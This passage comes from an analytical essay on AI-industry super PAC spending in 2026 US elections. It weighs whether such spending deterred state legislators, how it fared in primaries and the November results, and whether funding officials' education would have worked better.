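Their theory also predicts that a group concerned with one policy will give mostly to likely winners, whose help is worth most, and rely on threats in close races. In House elections from 1984 to 1990, groups that gave to both parties provided about $182,000 to the average candidate who won more than 60% of the vote, and about $133,000 to the average candidate in a closer race. Groups that favoured one party gave more to the average candidate in a closer race. Groups that gave to both parties almost never gave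 to both candidates in the same race.

Leading the Future resembles those groups. It funds both parties and mostly supports likely winners. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, and two primaries were still undecided, according to CNBC. Most of the industry's money was also unspent. Birnbaum and Allison reported in late June that it had pledged $275 million for federal and state races and had spent $44.5 million on federal primaries. This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that anyone felt threatened, because a group that only wanted friends in office or a good success rate would also back likely winners.

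#### A legislator's choice

The reasoning behind deterrence fits in one line. A legislator holds back from a bill when

p × d × V > G

Here p is the chance that the group will target her, d is how much an attack would reduce her chance of winning, V is how much she values her seat, and G is what she gains by acting, such as credit with voters or the satisfaction of passing a good law. This simplifies Chamon and Kaplan's idea and is not their own model.

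Suppose a legislator values her seat at 100 points and leading on an AI bill at 2. The group can afford six large campaigns, and 24 legislators around the country are considering similar bills, so her chance of being a target is 25%. She thinks an attack would cut her chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Her expected loss is 0.25 × 0.20 × 100 = 5 points, more than the 2 she would gain, so she drops the bill. All the numbers in this example and the table are invented.

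| Situation | Chance of attack | Cut in chance of winning | Expected loss | Gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leads on the bill | 25% | 20 points | 5 | 2 | Hold back |
| She leads, after an attack on someone else visibly fails | 25% | 5 points | 1.25 | 2 | Act |
| She leads, and 120 legislators do the same | 5% | 20 points | 1 | 2 | Act |
| She only co-sponsors | 2% | 20 points | 0.4 | 1 | Act |

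When an attack visibly fails, the threat weakens because other legislators expect less damage from future attacks, even though the group may have just as much money as before. If the attack makes its target more popular, they can even come to expect that being attacked would help them. Legislators are also safer when many of them act, since a group that can pay for six campaigns cannot punish 120 people, so threats of this kind work best on the few who go first.

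Legislators could draw opposite lessons from the Bores race. His loss might lead them to raise their estimate of d, but his rise from single digits to within 5,000 votes of winning might lead them to lower it, unless they also noticed how much his allies had spent. Piper argues that the threat was bound to be weaker than Fairshake's because Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI, which in these terms would raise G and lower d. Piper's premise was only partly true in June. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

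Chamon and Kaplan's theory only partly fits this case. They model a general election with a single interest group, whereas Bores faced a primary in which two groups fought each other. In their model, the group never has to carry out a threat, because candidates know exactly what it will do. Leading the Future did carry one out, against Bores, who had acted before the network existed. The attack could not have deterred him, but it makes sense as a way of teaching others what to expect.

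The threat may also be most effective in the smallest races, where money goes further. Meta's political committee spent $174,000 to support David Cook, a candidate for the Texas Senate. His opponent Rena Schroeder, who had opened her campaign by calling for an end to data centre construction, believes the money made it impossible for her to win. If she is right, about a fiftieth of $8 million could be enough to cost a state legislator her seat.

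Politicians may also overestimate the backing behind Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington quoted by Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. OpenAI denies funding or directing the network, but a legislator who believes one of the world's richest AI companies is behind it will expect more money to follow.

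### What state legislators did

#### New York

New York is the clearest case of legislators retreating, though the reason is uncertain. The RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to weaken it. The final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

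The order of events fits O'Farrell's charge. Legislators passed a strict bill before Leading the Future existed and accepted a milder one after it had launched and picked its first target. But Hochul could veto the bill, which gave legislators a strong reason to compromise whatever they thought of the super PAC. Companies were also lobbying against the strict version, and Trump signed his order against state AI rules in the same month. The change shows that opponents of the strict version had influence, but not that fear of election spending was the cause.

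#### Illinois

Illinois legislators went further than New York's while the campaign against Bores was at its height. In May 2026, 52 state senators voted for SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits, a requirement the industry had long opposed. The governor signed it in July. It is the first state law to require annual outside audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

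This vote is the best evidence that the spending didn't silence legislators generally, but the senators weren't defying the whole industry. OpenAI had just dropped its support for a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed SB 315 instead. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 315, as it had opposed the RAISE Act. Because the industry was divided and so many senators voted the same way, each senator had little reason to expect an attack.

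Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it passed, around the time Leading the Future backed the RAISE Act. In both cases, the network moved towards the legislators' position. It may have done so to please OpenAI or to improve its image, but praising a law makes it harder to frighten other states out of copying it.

One of the 52 senators was Robert Peters, who had run for Congress earlier in the year. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $1.4 million to support a rival candidate, Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Peters thinks he became a target because he had introduced bills to regulate AI. He said the spending "creates a chilling effect down-ballot", meaning that it changes how state and city politicians think about such laws. He didn't name anyone who had backed off, and his own vote shows that he hadn't.

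#### Utah

Early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused to stay quiet about it, attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign, and won his state Senate primary in June. He says he will keep working on AI in the Senate.

Fiefia's victory suggests that a Republican can defy both Trump and the industry on AI rules and still win. But because legislators face pressure from both, their silence is not necessarily a response to the industry's spending. The White House order describes state AI laws as an obstacle to winning a race for supremacy. A Republican who abandons an AI bill may be more afraid of the president than of a super PAC, and a state official of either party may be worried about lawsuits or federal funding.

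#### Candidates who took the money

The network had limited control even over the candidates it supported. It pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. In June, he broke with both Leading the Future and Trump by saying that states should lead in regulating AI companies. The network also endorsed three Democratic members of Congress, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Such statements don't rule out a vote for light national rules, but they show that candidates could openly favour some regulation and still receive the network's support.

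Rewards may have changed what candidates said more visibly than threats did. In January, Jackson published an article praising AI as a potential life-saver for people who care for relatives, a new issue in his district on the south side of Chicago, and the $1.4 million came afterwards. Jace Yarbrough, a Republican candidate in Texas, praised AI in print in February, and the network spent $130,000 to support him. Both men may have believed what they wrote, but the articles were also an easy way to attract a donor, and other candidates could see that it had worked.

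### What Congress did

Congress has given neither side what it wants. In 2025, before Leading the Future launched, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override existing and future state laws on AI safety. The same day, the Tech Oversight Project published a poll in which most voters in both members' districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbots and catastrophic risks. An opponent of the bill paid for the poll, which is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

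If Leading the Future's money was meant to push preemption through, it had failed so far. But Congress hadn't passed strict federal rules either, which is what we would expect to see if the spending had deterred legislators. Kovacevich told NPR in June that lawmakers seemed to be putting little energy into writing national AI standards before the midterms. Some may have been afraid of the super PACs, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress was stalled on nearly everything else too.

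### Why fear is hard to observe

No legislator seems to have said publicly that she dropped an AI bill because of Leading the Future. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because admitting it would make a legislator look weak to voters and show other interest groups that threats work on her. She can say instead that the bill needed more study. Chamon and Kaplan also found explicit threats hard to document, and relied partly on cases where an industry had changed whom it funded. For example, the tobacco industry's political committees gave Democrats 49% of their money in 1990 and 21% by 1998, after Democrats had supported laws against the industry.

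The people who do speak are a misleading sample. Bores, Peters and Fiefia all went ahead with their bills, so the press has covered legislators who resisted pressure and missed any who gave in. Those who warn of a chilling effect also tend to be the network's opponents, who benefit from portraying it as a bully. The network's supporters have an incentive to play down any intimidation, except when they are talking to the politicians they want to impress.

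By Perault and McCune's count, state legislators were introducing AI bills even faster in 2026 than in 2025, so they weren't avoiding the subject altogether. But the count doesn't settle the matter either, because a frightened legislator might replace a bill on the most advanced models with one on chatbots for children, leaving the total unchanged.

A better test would follow only the strict bills. Researchers could compare how many legislators were willing to lead on them before and after August 2025, in states where the network was active and states where it was not. They would also need to separate the effect of the super PACs from the effect of the White House order, which came four months after the network's launch. Interviews with legislative staff might help, especially if researchers promised anonymity and could check the answers against early drafts of the bills.

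## Did the spending fail, as O'Farrell predicted?

O'Farrell predicted that the AI industry's money would not win elections, that voters would turn against it as they learned who was paying, and that candidates who accepted it would suffer. Any of these predictions could come true without the others. A candidate can lose for reasons unrelated to her donors, for example, and voters who hate data centres may never have heard of Leading the Future.

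The election of November 3, 2026 tested these predictions. Democrats won both houses of Congress. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, by some measures the party's best result since Watergate.

### What the money won

Stan, citing Molly White's tracker, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That figure includes groups on opposing sides. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide for the Higher Ground Institute, puts the total at $72.3 million, of which groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Most of the "AI money" in these elections therefore came from groups opposed to Leading the Future.

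Some headlines also count crypto money, which brings the total to $250 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the first 12 competitive races with a known winner and found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the crypto industry spent about $64 million of the losing money trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. The AI groups themselves spent only about $7 million in the nine lost races, nearly $1 million of it from Public First.

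The AI groups lost so little in competitive races because they mostly stayed out of them. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The group's final total was about $10 million, mostly spent in safe seats.

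#### How safe seats inflate a win rate

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated those races by how open they were:

| Fairshake's candidate was | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| In a competitive race | 18 | 10 | 56% |
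| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

White's count differs slightly from Fairshake's, but the overall win rate is almost the same. Four-fifths of the races were safe, so Fairshake could have lost all 18 competitive ones and still advertised a win rate of 80%. It won about half of those 18. About half of the $154.5 million it spent also backed candidates who lost.

Any such count depends on who decides which races were competitive, and when. White's tracker uses the Cook Political Report's ratings, frozen in late October, as Citation Needed explains. That prevents anyone from relabelling a race after seeing the result. But a landslide can make a normally safe seat competitive. When Leading the Future announced its support for Aaron Flint in Montana before his primary, Fox News described the district as reliably Republican. Flint won the nomination but lost in November.

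#### The primaries

Leading the Future did better in primaries, where 25 of its first 28 candidates had won by July. Some of these wins are better evidence of influence than a November win in a safe seat, because a primary for an open seat can be competitive even when the general election is not.

Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, is a good example. The network's Republican arm spent about $372,000 broadcasting an ad that called him a "MAGA warrior". The ad didn't mention AI, apart from a line about technology investment to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune (2026) credits the ad with helping him win the nomination. That is plausible, but nobody can say how he would have done without it.

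Two weeks later, in Illinois, the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often", as Fortune (2026) put it. Crypto groups alone spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary, but she won it and then the seat.

Public First may have bought the most valuable primary win of all when it spent $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she was ahead by little more than 1,000 votes, and she went on to win. With a margin that small, advertising could have decided the result by changing very few minds.

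But a primary win does little for a donor if the candidate loses the general election. Public First also helped two Texas Republicans, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, who won their nominations after runoffs but lost in November.

#### Darline Graham in South Carolina

In competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Stan reports that two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support her. Other counts range from $3.2 million in the official filings that Gage used to $4.5 million in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). White's figure of nearly $4.1 million includes her primary runoff, so not all of that money was for November.

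Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews's ads portrayed Graham as the president's puppet, more concerned with promoting his data centre than with the cost of living. In her victory speech, Andrews said people in South Carolina should make decisions about their own communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies" (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*).

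This race fits O'Farrell's forecast better than any other Senate contest. The industry spent heavily, and Graham lost after her opponent tied her to it. But Democrats also flipped Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, where Leading the Future made no comparable effort, so Graham might have lost even without the AI money.

### Party explains most of the results

The table covers the main November contests involving candidates either network had supported, sometimes only in the primary. It combines Gage's results with Curi's list of candidates Leading the Future had backed.

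| Network | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost: Graham, Flint, Laurie Buckhout, Jay Feely | Won: Jared Moskowitz. Lost: Jimmy Gomez |
| Public First | Won: Pete Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Mealer, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener |

One of the nine Republicans and five of the six Democrats won. A candidate's party predicted the result far better than the ad funders' views did. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat, Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Singer. If voters had been punishing the AI industry's allies regardless of party, Moskowitz should have struggled.

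Leading the Future's record in competitive general elections looks bad by any count, but sources differ on how many races it lost. Hashim counts one loss, in South Carolina. Gage counts three, adding Flint's in Montana and Buckhout's in North Carolina, although White reports that the network spent its $509,000 for Buckhout in her primary. In a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, losing one race, or even three, is very weak evidence of whether the ads worked.

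Newsweek tried to isolate the effect of AI by rating every sitting member of Congress from 1, a sceptic, to 5, a "booster". It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters, and concluded that the members most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose. But Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centres, compared with 1.97 for Democrats. If most Republicans favour data centres, most defeated Republicans will too, even if no voter cared about the subject. To support its conclusion, Newsweek would need to show that boosters lost more often than other Republicans in similar districts.

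Other kinds of big political spending also failed that night. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. The big money was often on the Republican side, so voters may have been rejecting rich donors or Republicans in general. The night went better for billionaires in California, where a proposed wealth tax was trailing.

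White thinks November settled whether tech money had met a backlash or merely strong opponents, which the spring primaries had left open. The landslide makes that harder to judge, because the November results mix dislike of tech money with dislike of the president. A spring primary at least compares candidates of the same party.

Besides favouring safe seats, Leading the Future spent some of its money on candidates who hardly shared its aims. Hashim and Irwin note that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Even if the ads helped Moran, it's hard to see what the donors gained, except perhaps a chance to make their case to him.

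### What the groups said about their results

Leading the Future did not claim to have won. It said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It had been more confident in the spring, when it expanded into several Republican primaries after what Fox News called a string of wins.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its co-founder Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." The Democrats it backed won, but nearly all the Republicans it backed lost. Those losses matter because Public First wants both parties to adopt AI safeguards, and it now has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it spent money to elect.

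The Guardrails Alliance said its aim was to make AI money "politically toxic". Its claim is the closest to O'Farrell's own prediction about candidates.

### What research says about political ads

Research on advertising gives reason to expect small effects, with or without a backlash. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed real campaign ads to randomly chosen participants and compared their opinions with those of participants who had not seen the ads. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points.

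The effects were about the same whether an ad attacked or praised a candidate, and whether it came from an outside group or a candidate. But people already had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, while few had any about Alex Bores or Chris Gober.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) also studied less famous candidates, using results from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. To isolate the effect of ads, they tracked how votes changed as advertising changed, and compared neighbouring counties in different television markets. Residents of such counties are often similar but see different numbers of ads.

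They found that advertising affected elections at every level, and races for lower offices much more than presidential races. It worked mainly by changing people's minds, not by getting supporters to turn out. The effect depended on one side's advertising advantage over the other, so money that both sides spend can largely cancel out.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) were more pessimistic about general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* pooled 49 field experiments on contacts such as mailings, phone calls and visits, and its best estimate of their average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Kalla and Broockman did find that contact persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't rely on a party label.

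Timing matters too. In 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let political scientists randomize where and when some of its early television ads ran. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that the ads had a strong effect, but most of it disappeared within about a week.

These studies fit Leading the Future's results for the year fairly well. It often won in primaries but could do little for Republicans in November. An advantage of a point or two can decide a close race but not prevent a landslide. The network failed in competitive general elections, as this research suggests almost any advertiser in its position would have, whatever it was promoting.

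### Did voters turn on the money?

Voters turned against data centres, opposing the industry's side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. These votes are the clearest evidence of public feeling because voters were not choosing a candidate or party. They overstate the opposition somewhat, since residents are most likely to organise a measure where it is already strong.

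The polls point the same way:

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Building an AI data centre in the respondent's own area | 70% opposed |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much AI and data centres affected the respondent's vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

The Gallup figure comes from Semafor and the NBC figure from Gage. Gallup surveyed American adults in general, whereas exit polls survey people who have voted. Neither question was about regulating AI models, and neither mentioned election spending.

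The NBC result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people asked about one subject at a time can call many of them major. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in the Blue Rose Research survey from earlier in the year, which compared issues with each other. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill gave the same answer as one afraid of losing her job to AI. Some of the 56% may have wanted more data centres.

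Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win, but Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be right if Democrats used data centres as a vivid example in an argument about prices and corruption that they were already winning.

Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, described the election to Newsweek in roughly those terms. He said voters saw companies getting tax breaks while their own bills rose, and felt that these people had "worked the system". Brown's campaign used this argument in Ohio, where one of his ads accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and linked the money to a huge data centre in Wood County.

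O'Farrell specifically predicted that the backlash would grow fiercer as voters learned about the spending. The timing doesn't support him very well. Gallup found 70% opposition to nearby data centres in May, before his essay and before most of the advertising in the Bores race. People had reasons to oppose them that were unrelated to super PAC funding, such as noise, water and power bills.

Ads also helped shape voters' opinions. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centres, by Newsweek's count. That is nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor broadcast ads against data centres or the tech industry. Some of those ads may have made AI money less welcome, but they also make it impossible to know what voters would have thought without them.

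O'Farrell's idea has some experimental support. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* that an outside group's attack ads were less effective when people were told who had funded the group. This doesn't show a backlash, because an ad can become less effective without hurting the candidate it was meant to help.

### Did candidates suffer for taking it?

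The Guardrails Alliance campaigned against five candidates in the autumn, and all five lost. It began with digital, YouTube and streaming television ads against Flint, Feely and Gomez, and later added Husted and Buckhout. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout.

Another new super PAC, Tomorrow Together, attacked six Republicans over AI, and they also all lost. Gage describes the two groups' combined record as 11 for 11, which counts Husted twice because he was on both lists. Of the ten people targeted, nine were Republicans, and most were in close races in a terrible year for their party. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave against Republicans. A group that attacks candidates can inflate its success rate by choosing vulnerable ones, just as Fairshake inflated its own by backing favourites.

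Gomez's defeat is the most interesting because a national swing against Republicans cannot explain it. He is a Democrat, and his opponent in Los Angeles, Angela Gonzales-Torres, is a democratic socialist. The race was still too close to call the next morning, so a modest advertising campaign could have tipped it. Flint's and Feely's races were also undecided then. But Gomez was an incumbent, and he may have lost because Democratic voters wanted someone more combative than him. One close race is not enough evidence to tell whether the advertising or that preference mattered.

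Moskowitz is the obvious counterexample, since he won in a competitive district with Leading the Future's support. Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco also complicates O'Farrell's prediction. Shortly before the election, Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws. Support from a network with an AI company behind it evidently didn't keep him from winning in one of the most Democratic cities in the country. Voters may have minded the money less because it was for regulation, or they may not have noticed it.

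Donations made directly to candidates offer another rough check. Citation Needed lists 20 candidates who received such money from AI companies and executives in races where no AI super PAC was active. Fourteen of them have a recorded result from November:

| Party | Candidates with a result | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Republicans | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The three Republicans who won ran in states or districts that raters considered likely or certain to elect a Republican. In North Carolina's Senate race, both candidates took the industry's money. Roy Cooper, the Democrat, received $99,500 and won, while Michael Whatley received $37,000. These sums are small, opponents may never have mentioned them, and some of the donors may favour regulation. But if taking AI money were enough by itself to hurt a candidate, it would probably have hurt at least a few of the Democrats.

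A pollster could settle this by showing one randomly chosen group of voters an ordinary attack on a candidate and another group the same attack with a line about the candidate's AI donors, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Campaigns often run such experiments privately, and the Guardrails Alliance may have done so, but it would have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

So far, the best evidence that AI money can hurt a candidate is that skilled politicians thought it could. Andrews campaigned against "Data Center Darline", and Doug Fiefia won a Republican primary in Utah while attacking AI super PACs. Brown said in his victory speech, "I do not work for data centers." Politicians don't usually use a victory speech to repeat a message they think cost them votes. But these attacks were mostly about data centres and the candidate's loyalties, with the super PAC as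 supporting evidence. In July, Axios judged that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

### The donors' retreat

Some of Leading the Future's backers had lost confidence in it well before November. Greg Brockman, whose second $25 million never arrived, told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the network's spending, according to Stan, who cites the Wall Street Journal.

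In June, OpenAI said in a published statement, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Ten days later, Brockman sent OpenAI's staff the message ruling out a further gift.

Brockman backed away too early to be responding to the November results, and the gift was already late before the Bores primary. Employees had criticised his first donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, and the Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his change of mind. O'Farrell had warned that the money would hurt candidates, but in this case it hurt a donor within his own company.

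In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The conservative site Townhall turned this into the headline *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). A week later Ron Conway, another of the network's donors, said through an associate that he regretted the spending.

Altman's remark agrees with O'Farrell, but it is weak evidence about voters. He made it a month before the election, after Leading the Future's candidates had won most of their primaries and Bores had lost. He also had a motive to distance his company from a super PAC that many people, including congressional staff, mistook for OpenAI's own.

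Hashim and Irwin also found that Leading the Future reported no donations between July and September. They blame the network for alienating donors from both parties, as Fairshake had, and for underestimating how much money its opponents could raise. They think it also misjudged public opinion by committing itself to overriding state laws just as voters were coming to want more regulation.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen similarly told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centre boom. That would explain why the network held back in the autumn. But a group that had always preferred safe seats would have done much the same, so the network's caution doesn't prove that it had lost its nerve.

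Published figures for its remaining cash differ. Bot Mutiny cites $34 million, from The Intercept's late October analysis, while Stan gives just over $20 million after the election. Even the lower figure would pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear such a campaign less than they did, and White says the same of Fairshake now that Brown, its most famous victim, is back in the Senate.

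Andreessen and Horowitz have not publicly joined the retreat. They and their firm supplied most of the network's money, so if they keep paying, it can survive without Brockman and Conway. Hashim thinks the remaining donors will regroup around a much more partisan plan for 2028, which would mean giving up the bipartisan method they took from Fairshake.

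## Would education and research have been a better use of the money?

O'Farrell's essay ends with a list of things the AI industry could pay for instead of consultants and attack ads. He gives no amounts or order of priority, but he links most of the items to existing work.

| What the industry could fund | An example he links to |
|---|---|
| University courses on AI for politicians, regulators, civil society groups and the public | Stanford's boot camp for congressional staff |
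| Trials of AI in health care, local government and schools | A National League of Cities programme for local governments |
| A "moonshot" to show that AI can find a cure for cancer | The federal Cancer Moonshot |
| Policy institutes on jobs, sharing the gains and safety | The Center for AI Safety |
| International cooperation on AI risk | A MacArthur Foundation publication |

The $125 million that he says Leading the Future raised would go much further on some of these than on others. Congress authorised $1.8 billion over seven years for the Cancer Moonshot in 2016, so the whole sum would have added about 7% to that programme. It would be a very large sum for a policy institute or a university course. The courses are the easiest item to check, because Stanford has run one every summer since 2022 and congressional rules require the university to disclose what it spends on travel.

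### The Stanford boot camp

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs the course over three days in August for the aides who advise members of Congress and draft their bills, whereas O'Farrell wants to teach politicians themselves. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* counts 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties.

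Even a small course can reach the people who write AI law. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for that year's course, lists 24 staffers. One handles AI for Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had released a draft preemption bill two months earlier. The staffer's biography mentions his work on preemption.

The 2026 course had 15 classes on subjects such as data, chips, safety, health care, energy, national security and AI agents. Most of the teachers were Stanford academics. Those teaching the governance class included Rob Reich, a political theorist who had recently advised the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold the makers of AI systems accountable.

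Companies had a smaller but prominent part. The speakers in the class on the role of business were an investor, a director from Google DeepMind, and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at dinner that evening. Perault had also taught in 2025, alongside Google's head of AI policy, and OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke at one of that year's dinners. The programme that O'Farrell presents as a model for a better use of the money therefore already includes a speaker from his former firm.

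The attendance figures show that staffers want to take the course, but Stanford does not seem to have published any evaluation of whether it changes what they know or what their bosses do.

The course also doesn't reach state legislators, who have done the most on AI and whose laws are at the centre of the election fight. HAI helped run a similar boot camp for California in 2024, but a nationwide programme would need many more.

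### What $125 million would buy

The public filings cover travel, hotels and meals. For one House aide in 2025, Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) lists $719.03 for transport, $576 for three nights in a hotel, $322 for meals and $85.40 for local travel, a total of $1,702.43. Stanford had estimated $2,098 per person when it applied for approval on the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form*. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists 24 trips in 2022 that cost a total of $51,349. The Hoover Institution (2026), a policy institute at Stanford, spent $2,143.38 on a three-night visit in spring 2026.

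Dividing $125 million by each figure gives the number of places it would cover:

| Basis | Cost per person | Places |
|---|---|---|
| One House aide, 2025 | $1,702 | about 73,400 |
| Stanford's estimate, 2025 | $2,098 | about 59,600 |
| Average trip, 2022 | $2,140 | about 58,400 |
| Hoover visit, 2026 | $2,143 | about 58,300 |

These numbers are far too high for a real programme because they leave out the cost of teachers, organisers and classrooms. Suppose those cost another $10,000 per person, which is probably a generous guess. With Stanford's estimated travel cost included, $125 million would then pay for about 10,300 places. The country has roughly 7,400 state legislators and 535 members of Congress, so all of them could attend, with more than 2,000 places left for regulators and staff.

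Finding enough teachers would be harder than funding a programme of that size. Stanford teaches fewer than 30 people a year, so it would take over three centuries to fill 10,300 places alone. Fifty universities, each teaching 30 people twice a year, could fill them in about three and a half years. Some universities have already started. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reports that Johns Hopkins taught about 50 congressional staffers in Washington in July 2024, after Princeton had held similar sessions. Teaching people where they work also saves most of the travel costs.

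The full $125 million was never available, since Leading the Future's super PACs had disclosed only $80.8 million by November. But the programme doesn't need $125 million. The $8.2 million that Think Big spent against Alex Bores would have covered travel for about 3,900 people, and the roughly $21 million spent on his side, about 10,000.

### Whether informing officials changes policy

The best evidence comes from two experiments with Brazilian local politicians, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The larger one took place at a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on how to increase tax revenue. An instructor explained that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and went through the studies showing this. The other 937 mayors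 received no invitation.

Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their towns were sending reminders. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance that a town sent reminders by 10 percentage points, a large effect for 45 minutes of teaching. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised the chance by about 4 points on average.

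In the other experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, could give up lottery tickets to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most changed their beliefs when they saw the results, giving more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter did not. The researchers found little sign that the officials accepted only the evidence that suited them.

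AI regulation is a much harder case. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. The mayors already wanted more revenue, they could act without a legislature, and an organisation they trusted hosted the session. Nobody was spending millions to oppose the letters. An American legislator who learns about AI safety still has to persuade hundreds of colleagues, and the experts teaching her may disagree about what the evidence shows.

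A trial in the US Congress comes closer to O'Farrell's proposal. Researchers at Penn State randomly assigned congressional offices to a service that connected them with experts on child and family policy, who answered the offices' questions. Compared with the other offices, these offices came to value research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. The results are encouraging, but most bills never become law, and citing research doesn't necessarily make a bill better.

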